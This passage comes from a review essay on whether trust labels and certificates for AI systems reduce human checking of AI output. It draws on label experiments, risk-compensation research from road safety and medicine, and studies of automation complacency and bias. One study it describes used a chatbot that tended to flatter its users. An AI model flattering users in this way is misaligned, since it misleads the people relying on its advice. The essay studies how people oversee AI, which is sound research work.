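The first experiment avoids this problem because its comparison group read nothing about labels. The label still raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the experiment was small, and its sample of mostly young people recruited through social media isn't a very good guide to how a penalty works in the general population.

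Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, helps to separate the benefit of a good label from the penalty for a bad one. She showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness and some with no label. The better the grade, the more people trusted a product, the more they wanted to use it and the more money they thought it was worth. Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with the intermediate grade.

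So people seem to give an unlabelled product the benefit of the doubt unless someone draws their attention to the missing label. Pfeuffer notes that when a label only marks products that passed, its absence is ambiguous, because the product may have failed or its maker may never have applied. Most AI products today carry no notice that they lack a certificate, so Pfeuffer's unlabelled products are probably a better comparison for them than the systems in Almeida's third experiment.

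### Certificates that left trust unchanged

In the financial experiment, where the certificate had no effect on trust, participants had an imaginary €100,000 to invest through an online bank. (The paper's abstract gives the sum as €10,000, but this must be a mistake, since the median investment was €60,000.) One group got an automated adviser without quality assurance, and another got the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, the German inspection body. A third group's adviser came with a mathematical proof that it respected a client's preferences, and the fourth group had a certified human adviser.

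Average trust was 3.16 for the automated adviser without assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The median investment was €50,000 without assurance, €50,000 with the certificate and €65,000 with the proof. The researchers find the higher figure suggestive, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The only clear effect was that people felt they better understood how the adviser worked when it came with some assurance, particularly a proof.

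A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the certificate's effect on trust between a fall of 0.31 points and a rise of 0.11. That range is hard to reconcile with the rise of 0.34 in the bacteria experiment, assuming the two studies used the same scale. The result for mistrust, which seems to come from the questionnaire's vigilance questions, is less informative. Average scores were 3.97 without assurance and 3.93 with the certificate. The same calculation allows for a fall of up to 0.22, so this result is compatible with the 0.20 fall in vigilance in the bacteria experiment.

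Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals had an effect only among people who trusted the issuer. This does not show that choosing a respected issuer would make a seal effective, because the researchers could not have assigned people at random to trust an institution. People who trust institutions may be more willing to trust a system that an institution recommends, or they may be more trusting of everything. Participants wanted proofs of a system's correctness more than any other kind of seal, although they understood those seals least.

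One explanation for such results comes from a 2020 study of website seals. As Tausch and colleagues describe it, a seal can raise trust in a site that people regard as fairly untrustworthy, but it adds nothing once their trust is above a certain threshold. This would be mildly reassuring, because a certificate would then do little to make people who already trust a system more complacent.

The idea fits some of the evidence. Scharowski's participants gained more trust in the high-stakes systems, where their trust started lower, but also gained some in systems they already rated at almost 67 out of 100. Almeida's third experiment fits less well. People considered the music and television systems more competent than those for job and university applications, but the label raised both ratings by about the same amount.

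The threshold is an even worse explanation for the difference between the bacteria experiment and the financial one. Without a certificate, average trust was 3.19 in the bacteria experiment and 3.16 in the financial one. If both studies used the same five-point scale, people started with almost the same trust, but the certificate raised it in only one of them. The threshold might still depend on the kind of task, since experience with financial advisers is different from experience with bacteria, but it explains less the more it varies between tasks.

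Another possible reason is the wording. Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV had tested the adviser and that it met the necessary standards, but added that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Almeida's participants read that experts had verified their system, with no comparable warning. A single sentence on the limits of a certificate might be enough to remove its effect on trust. This is my best guess at why the two studies differ so much, but nobody has tested it by showing people the same certificate with and without the warning.

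People's opinion of the label matters too. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* was an experiment with 180 people on job interviews run by AI. Participants found employers less attractive if they used these interviews, partly because the procedure seemed less fair. Their judgement of a certified procedure depended crucially on whether they trusted the label. A seal can even do harm. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 people, people who were sceptical of a website's seal mistrusted the company more and felt less protected.

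### What the experiments measured

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires about hypothetical systems. Earlier research on automation found that stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gives a recent example, with a warning label instead of an approval. In this experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter its users, and some saw a warning about the flattery. The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

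If a warning can lower trust without making people much more resistant to advice, a certificate might raise trust without making them less careful. But the two effects may not be symmetrical. Resisting advice takes effort, which people must make to heed a warning but have an excuse to skip when a system is certified. A certificate may therefore reduce checking more easily than a warning increases it.

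Intention to use a system doesn't measure carelessness either. A doctor may agree to try a product only because it is certified, and then check every result for the first month. Scharowski asked a question closer to reliance, and 71% of participants said they would be more likely to accept an AI system's decision if it had a label. But accepting a decision more often is reasonable if the label is a good one, and survey answers may not match what people do when they have many outputs to check and little time.

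Participants in the financial experiment made a decision, but with imaginary money. Tausch and colleagues think the lack of real stakes may explain why their certificate had no effect, and they are planning a version with real incentives. The bacteria experiment recorded whether people followed advice, so it is the best behavioural evidence on AI certificates so far. But following advice doesn't show that someone checked it, because anyone who agrees with the AI counts as following its advice, whether or not they looked carefully at the sample.

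These experiments were also short. Scharowski's survey took about 15 minutes, and participants in the financial experiment read about five years in a single paragraph. A radiologist may use the same certified product every day for years, and long experience with reliable automation can reduce monitoring even without a certificate. The certificate's effect might fade as she gets to know the product, as it did within one session in the bacteria experiment. But the certificate might matter most on the first day, when the hospital decides how many scans she has to reread and everyone gets used to that number.

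## Risk compensation: evidence from other safety measures

Experiments on certified AI have barely measured how often people check its output, but researchers have studied *risk compensation* with cars, helmets and medical treatments for about fifty years. The theory is that people "use up" added safety by acting more riskily, as James Hedlund put it in a 2000 lecture surveying the evidence.

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes Gibson and Crooks, who argued as early as 1938 that more efficient brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. Better brakes let a driver stop in a shorter distance, but drivers soon learn this and leave less room.

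It matters a great deal how much of the safety people use up. Suppose engineers expect airbags to cut deaths by 25%, from 100 a year to 75, as long as everyone drives as before. The share of the benefit that people lose by driving differently is

offset = (expected reduction − actual reduction) / expected reduction.

If deaths fall only to 85, the offset is partial, at (25 − 15) / 25, or 40%. If deaths stay at 100, the offset is full. If they rise to 110, the offset is 140%, and the airbags have left people worse off.

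People often confuse the claim that a safety measure makes people less careful with the claim that it does more harm than good. If drivers speed up when they wear a seat belt, the extra speed probably offsets some of the belt's benefit, but the belt may still save many lives. Similarly, approval of an AI system could make people less careful with it and still do more good than harm. Approval does more harm than good only if the loss of caution offsets more than 100% of its safety benefit.

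### Peltzman and the American car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, penetration-resistant windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that these rules hadn't reduced road deaths.

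Peltzman applied the economics of consumer demand to risky driving. A driver who speeds gets a shorter or more exciting journey but is more likely to die. Safety features make a crash at a given speed less likely to kill the driver, and people usually do more of something when its drawbacks shrink. The theory therefore predicts some offset to the safety gain, but not its size. As Vrolix points out, a driver in Peltzman's model can speed up and still be safer than before the rules.

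Peltzman estimated the size of the offset from American accident figures for 1947 to 1972. He used the years before the rules to project what the death rate would have been without them, accounting for alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. Actual death rates were no lower than this projection. His most confident claim was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents causing property damage had increased. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from the same year, Peltzman (1975) made a milder claim about behaviour, that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

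The weak point is the projection of how many people would have died on American roads in 1970 without the rules, which nobody could observe directly. If the model predicted too few deaths, rules that worked would look useless. Critics who reanalysed the data reported numerous errors and found that the model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham later kept Peltzman's general method but extended the data to 1981 and added factors he had left out, such as car weight and the share of traffic on rural roads. They found signs that pedestrians and cyclists were at greater risk, but according to Vrolix, the increase was much smaller than needed to cancel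 out the lives saved inside cars.

*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) analysed individual vehicles instead of national trends, using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and adjusting for vehicle type and age. The safety standards were associated with substantially fewer deaths of car occupants per mile travelled, which Robertson estimated at about 37,000 fewer deaths in total. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory would suggest more. This doesn't prove that drivers were as careful as before, since dual brakes may have helped them avoid pedestrians, but it is hard to reconcile with a full offset.

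### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of *risk homeostasis*, people have a target risk, which is the level of risk they are willing to accept. They keep comparing it with the risk they perceive, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes the accident rate in this theory as the output of a closed control loop.

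On Wilde's view, the accident rate behaves like the temperature in a house with a thermostat. Insulating the house saves fuel, but the rooms stay at the temperature on the dial. Similarly, better brakes or wider roads would not lower the accident rate for good, because only a change in how much risk people want would do that. The predicted offset is therefore practically 100% in the long run.

Wilde's favourite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply immediately after the change but returned to their earlier level within about a year, according to Vrolix. Drivers presumably felt in danger and took more care until they got used to the new side of the road.

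The Swedish case suggests that people respond to how dangerous a road feels. However, a temporary scare would produce the same pattern even if nobody had a fixed target level of risk, so the case isn't much evidence for the stronger theory. That theory is also hard to test. Wilde doesn't explain in detail how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it, so when deaths fall for good after a new safety measure, a defender can always say that the target fell too.

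### Anti-lock brakes in taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, used them to test Wilde's theory on taxi drivers in Munich. They chose anti-lock brakes because the brakes had done well in tests but weren't yet widespread. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

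The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took sharper turns, stayed in their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. When the researchers analysed another year of accidents at the same company, they found no difference in the overall number or severity, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

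This taxi experiment is probably the best evidence for a large offset. Because the researchers assigned the taxis at random, the result can't be due to reckless drivers choosing the better brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. This overestimate resembles the mistake of a buyer who thinks a certificate covers more than it does.

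*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, a study of taxis on the route between Oslo and its airport, found a smaller but more precise change. Drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front at a distance of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers without them. At 60 km/h, that is about 10 metres less room. The study found no relationship between anti-lock brakes and speed, but dense traffic may have kept drivers from going as fast as they wanted. The drivers were also not assigned their brakes at random.

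Ordinary motorists may react less than taxi drivers. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, gave drivers cars with recording instruments for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The brakes had no significant effect on any measure of driving. A month may be too short to learn what the brakes can do, or taxi drivers may have more to gain from hurrying.

Accident statistics can also show an offset that carelessness didn't cause. Evans and Gerrish analysed two-car collisions in five American states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Vrolix thinks this is most likely because a car that stops quickly surprises a driver behind who can't. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which looks more like the result of drivers following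 more closely or going faster. In Britain, TRL, a transport research organisation, linked the brakes to more accidents among women and older men, and suspected that many of these drivers couldn't benefit from the brakes as manufacturers had designed them.

Disappointing results after a safety improvement are therefore not enough to show that people became careless. Researchers need to observe what people do, as they did in Munich and Oslo.

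### Seat-belt laws

Researchers can separate the protection seat belts give from their effect on driving by looking at pedestrian deaths. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if a seat-belt law leads to more pedestrian deaths, drivers are probably being less careful.

Several early studies found this pattern. After Britain's seat belt law took effect in January 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about attributing the increases to belts, since other things had changed too. In the United States, Evans and Graham estimated that seat belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where the police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for another offence, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

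Even by these estimates, the extra deaths outside cars would be far fewer than the lives saved inside them. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 people outside cars were killed on US roads each year. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year. If deaths among everyone outside cars rose by the 14.3% estimated for cyclists, there would be 715 extra deaths a year, about a quarter of the number of lives saved.

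*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) questions whether there was even this much compensation. It uses data on belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997 and points out a problem with earlier studies that compared belt use with deaths. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't affect how anyone drives. A researcher might mistake this for compensation.

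They addressed this by looking only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, which works if states didn't time their laws to match changes in how dangerous their roads were. Laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where the police needed another reason to stop the car, and by about 22 points where they didn't. In this analysis, belt use clearly reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people.

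Cohen and Einav estimate that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Their results for pedestrians and cyclists don't support the idea that more careless driving explains the gap. It may instead exist because the people most likely to crash are the last to buckle up. They cite studies showing that cautious people are more likely to obey the law, and a belt is less likely to save the life of someone who rarely crashes.

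Nearly twenty years later, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the estimates and added data up to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a car just for an unworn belt cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most of their analyses again found no effect on people outside cars, but when they gave larger states more weight, three of four analyses linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths in this group. A small offset therefore remains possible, but a full offset on Wilde's scale does not fit these data.

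Experiments on individual drivers find some compensation. Streff and Geller had people drive go-carts round a track, and those who first drove without a seat belt sped up once they put one on. In Janssen's study on a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands, people who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when they had to wear one. In a follow-up, new belt wearers were also more likely to follow other vehicles closely.

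People may respond most when they can compare driving with and without the protection. If so, certifying software that a radiologist has already used for a year might affect her more than if it had been certified from the start. None of the experiments on AI labels followed people through such a change at work.

### Helmets, HIV prevention and masks

In a laboratory study, Gamble and Walker (2016), *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults*, had participants wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group scored significantly higher on measures of risk taking and sensation seeking, even though a helmet couldn't make the tasks any safer.

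This isn't risk compensation in Peltzman's sense, since the helmet didn't make anyone in the experiment safer. Gamble and Walker suggest that it unconsciously reminded people of safety, which made them more willing to take risks in general. If they are right, a trust label could make people careless even about problems they know it doesn't cover. But psychologists have had trouble replicating many experiments on such unconscious reminders, so this one result is weak evidence.

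Research on actual cycling is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) describes one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't. In a third, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet took risks more often than those who said they didn't, but some may have bought a helmet because they already planned to ride dangerously. The review also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effects.

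Some of the best medical evidence comes from HIV prevention. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from women, and health officials feared that circumcised men would stop using condoms. According to *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, randomised trials found little or no such change. However, the men in those trials also received intensive health education, which may have kept them careful, so the result may not hold for men circumcised without it. Experiments on AI have a similar problem when researchers carefully explain what a certificate means.

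People have also worried about risk compensation with PrEP, a drug taken before sex to prevent HIV infection. *Give PrEP a chance* argues against relying on the concept and calls Peltzman's original results erroneous. It distinguishes risk compensation from *disinhibition*, in which a person stops holding back because, for example, he is drunk and no longer cares about the danger. Similarly, a radiologist who skips scans at the end of a night shift because she is exhausted isn't compensating for an AI system's certificate, and taking the certificate away wouldn't make her more careful. *Long-Acting Lipid-Lowering Injectables and Behavioral Moral Hazard*, a systematic review from 2026, still describes the findings on PrEP as mixed. It suggests that people's incentives to take precautions may change when someone else provides the protection, as a certifier does.

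During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people similarly worried that mask wearers would keep less distance from others. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* treats this as plausible and distinguishes it from a more speculative kind of compensation, in which protection in one part of life leads people to take more risk in another. For AI, the likelier response would be to check less for the faults that an assessor tested for. People would check less for unrelated faults, such as privacy problems in a system that passed an accuracy test, only if they compensated in the more speculative way or misread the certificate.

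### Hedlund's conditions, applied to a trust label

People compensate for some safety measures and not for others. Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix summarises. People are likely to compensate if they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so.

Not everyone who uses an AI system sees its trust label. The manager who buys the system for a hospital will probably have read about its certificate, but a radiologist who uses the system each morning may not know it has one. She can't become less careful because of a certificate she doesn't know about, although she may follow a schedule that the manager wrote with the certificate in mind. She would see a logo on the login screen every day, but she might soon stop noticing it.

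It is less clear whether the label affects her. Better brakes change how a car handles, so the driver can feel the difference. A label doesn't change the software, so it can only affect how careful people are by making them feel safer. The certificate in the bacteria experiment seems to have made people feel safer, but the one in the financial experiment didn't. By this condition, a label that people don't believe shouldn't make them less careful.

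People usually have a strong motive to check an AI's work less carefully. Checking is slow and dull, and a doctor with a backlog saves time on every scan she doesn't reread. Drivers also give something up by being careful, but a driver with nowhere to be gains little by speeding, whereas hospitals often buy AI to save their doctors' time. The motive is weaker for a doctor who would lose her licence over a missed tumour.

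Users differ most in how free they are to decide how carefully to check an AI system's output. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash can choose whether to check the answer with a doctor. A radiologist whose employer requires her to open every scan has less choice, though she still decides how closely to look at each one.

The conditions therefore suggest that the users most likely to become less careful are those who see and believe the label, have too much to do, and work with little supervision. They don't give the size of the effect, and Hedlund designed them for road safety, so they are more useful for choosing which users to study than for predicting what those users will do.

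### How a label differs from a seat belt

A seat belt makes crashes less deadly, so drivers who wear one could speed up a little and still be safer than without it. A certificate describes a product without making it safer. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system, but only one knows that it is certified. The system makes the same mistakes in both. If doctors at the hospital that knows check less because of the certificate, even a small drop in useful checks makes their patients less safe.

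Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg that distinguishes objective safety (how safe a road is) from subjective safety (how safe it feels). In this model, accidents become more likely when subjective safety rises by more than objective safety. The model fits the approval of an AI system well, because a label on an unchanged system raises only subjective safety.

This makes risk compensation more worrying for AI than for cars, unless the assessment led to a safer system or the doctors had been checking more than they needed to.

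A little arithmetic shows how a label could change what a sensible person does. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of all errors, and each uncaught error causes 300 minutes of extra work. If a user thinks 2% of outputs are wrong, she expects checking to save three minutes per output on average, so it is worth doing. If she comes to think only 1% are wrong because of a label, she expects it to save a minute and a half, and she stops. That is the right decision if the label is accurate. If the true error rate is still 2%, she loses a minute per output on average and sees no reason to start checking again unless she finds out about the errors.

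Another difference is who gets hurt. A reckless driver may kill a pedestrian, but he also risks his own life, which probably limits how much he compensates. When a hospital's AI misses a tumour, the patient bears most of the harm. This is related to what insurers call *moral hazard*, where people take fewer precautions when someone else will pay for the loss and can't see how careful they are. It seems reasonable to expect a deployer in this position to be more careless than a driver.

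But this doesn't mean that the label makes more of a difference. If the user in the example bore only a third of the cost of an error, a check would save her just one minute at an error rate of 2%. She wouldn't check even without a label, so the label couldn't make her check less. People who bear little of the risk may be careless to begin with, and any checking they do may depend on rules. The label could then do more damage if it leads managers or officials to relax those rules than if it changes users' minds about particular outputs.

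Researchers have found more compensation for measures that prevent accidents, such as anti-lock brakes, than for measures that make accidents less harmful, such as airbags. (The evidence on airbags is mixed. Peterson and colleagues found that injury claims rose in some years after carmakers introduced airbags, but not in others.) A label that promises fewer errors seems closer to brakes than to airbags, which would strengthen the comparison with Munich.

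Lund and O'Neill argued that drivers compensate for better brakes because the brakes give them direct and immediate feedback. A driver can brake late, feel the car stop in time, and brake a little later on the next corner. An airbag gives no such feedback until a crash. A certificate for an AI system doesn't give it either, which weakens the case that approval makes people less careful.

Nobody seems to have measured risk compensation for a protection that consists only of software running in the background. The viewpoint article *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening From Interactions With Search Engines* (2020) considers search engines that could detect signs of illness in what people type. Users who know about the screening might assume that it will warn them if anything is wrong, and not see a doctor even when they think they should.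 Yet only about 16% of users had searched for their symptoms before their diagnosis, so for most people the software would have had no symptom searches to analyze. The article recommends that such a service warn people when it can't screen them. Its account of over-reliance is an argument, not an experimental finding. The people it describes would get no feedback from the software, because they would see no warning whether they were healthy or the software had missed their illness.

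## Automation complacency: how monitoring declines with a reliable system

Using a reliable system every day can make people less careful with it, whether or not anyone has approved it. The radiologists at the hospital in the first section might well have stopped rereading normal scans even if nobody had certified the software.

Radiologists have a reason to stop rereading scans that software calls normal. Suppose the software is wrong about one in every 1,000 of these scans, and rereading a scan takes 30 seconds. A radiologist then spends more than eight hours rereading for each mistake she finds. Her attention is limited, so she shifts it to work where it makes a visible difference, such as reading the scans that the software flagged. This becomes automation complacency when she monitors the software less than its real failure rate warrants.

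Complacency differs from automation bias, which is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose the software puts a scan with a tumour in the normal pile. A complacent radiologist never opens it, while one with automation bias opens it and notices a faint shadow, but signs it off because the software called it normal. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They studied the first failure after a long run of correct advice, and treated missing advice as a test of complacency and wrong advice as a test of automation bias.

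### The 1993 experiment

The classic evidence comes from two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

The participants used a simple flight simulator on a PC. They steered with a joystick and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level, while a computer monitored four gauges for them. The gauges showed 16 faults in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

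For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56%). For the other half, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

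In the first ten minutes, the two groups didn't differ significantly. In all eleven later blocks, people whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures, averaging about 33% compared with about 82% for people whose computer varied in reliability. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant-reliability group then did better but never caught up with the other group.

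The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block were about as inattentive as people whose computer missed two. The groups were so small that a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected, but the result still suggests that people relaxed because the computer was predictable, even when it wasn't very good.

Parasuraman and his co-authors had expected consistency to matter because of an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She used the term *premature cognitive commitment* for a mindset that forms when someone first encounters a device and strengthens each time they encounter it again in the same way. People whose computer kept changing had less chance to form a fixed view of it.

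Parasuraman and colleagues then gave people only the gauges to watch, with no steering or fuel to manage. People detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. The problem arose when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for a radiologist with a backlog, so drowsiness alone doesn't explain it.

### Rare failures are harder to see

Looking at every output doesn't fully solve the problem, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

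The likely reason is that people decide when to stop looking partly from experience. If nearly every picture is empty, a quick "no" is nearly always right, so they get faster and sometimes give up before they find the tool.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested a more mundane explanation. People who press the "no" key hundreds of times in a row may press it by reflex and notice the tool a moment too late. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. This explanation would be good news for radiologists, who can usually correct a report before sending it.

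But a study of real mammograms found a large effect in people who weren't pressing keys in a hurry. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%.

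An accurate AI system creates the same conditions for anyone who checks it, because the better the system is, the rarer errors are among the outputs it labels normal. A hospital can make its radiologists open every scan, but they may still look too briefly to see a tumour. Part of the decline in monitoring therefore comes from the software's accuracy and would remain even if the radiologists didn't know the software was certified.

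### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined complacency in part as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki focused on the word "unjustified". Nobody can look at everything at once, so even a person who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that she was complacent, a researcher therefore has to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

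In the 1993 experiment, each fault that the computer missed stayed visible on the gauges for ten seconds. A participant had to check the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, to be certain of seeing the only two faults that an 87.5% reliable computer missed. If she looked every 30 seconds and recognised every fault on sight, she would catch a third of them, about the same share as the constant group caught. To catch 82%, she would have to look about every 12 seconds. Which rate is better depends on how serious a missed fault is and how much each look disrupts her steering and fuel management. The experiment didn't specify either, and its instructions told people to concentrate on the other tasks.

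*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model meant to supply the missing standard for this kind of simulator. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculates which way has the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. The researchers took this as evidence against complacency as the cause of their poor performance.

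There are two good replies. One comes from the 1992 report, where the people who caught over 80% of the failures did no worse at their other tasks, at least not by a statistically significant amount. If the constant group could have caught many more failures at little cost to their steering or fuel, it's hard to believe that they had divided their attention in the best way. (Small experiments can miss real costs, so this isn't conclusive.)

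The other reply to Moray and Inagaki is to accept their terms and measure complacency by how much people check, rather than how many errors they miss. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and recorded which ones people opened. Participants opened too few, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

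Complacency probably exists, but counting missed failures exaggerates it. The objection also matters to the debate about approval, because a radiologist might check the software's output as often as her beliefs about it justify and still check too seldom because those beliefs are wrong. If she already divides her attention sensibly, telling her to concentrate won't help much, and she needs a better estimate of how often the software fails.

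### Experts, practice and warnings

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when several tasks competed for their attention. Practice alone didn't remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. They argue that complacency and automation bias largely share a cause, because in both cases people give too little attention to evidence that would contradict the machine.

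Experience and training can reduce over-reliance on automation, even if they can't prevent it. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones, though they still got fewer than half of those cases right. Bahner and her co-authors found that people checked more if they had experienced automation failures during training, but some still checked too little.

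A general warning seems to do less. The 1993 participants knew that the computer would miss faults, but most of those with a computer of constant reliability missed those faults anyway. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger instruction. In the study, 131 people classified images using supposed AI advice, which the researchers had written themselves so that they could make it worse for part of the session. Some participants were told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice, while the others got neutral information. The sceptical instruction made performance worse.

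One possible explanation is that blanket scepticism makes people reject good advice along with bad. A person who doubts every output equally still can't tell which ones need her attention. This is one reason to doubt that a disclaimer under a certificate would restore much caution, even if it removes the certificate's effect on trust, as the financial experiment hints it might.

### Doctors given wrong advice

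Most recent experiments with professionals measure how far participants follow wrong advice, which tests automation bias more than complacency. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trial with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

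In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained some planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

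The paper attributes this gap to automation bias, but part of it probably arose because doctors in the comparison group got correct advice on all six cases, while the others got it on only three. A doctor who recognised a planted error and ignored it still had to solve that case without help, and might do worse than a colleague who was given the right answer. The trial would have needed a third group that worked without AI to separate the harm of bad advice from the effect of not having good advice.

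In an older study, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, their accuracy fell by about 11 points, to 61.7%, when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

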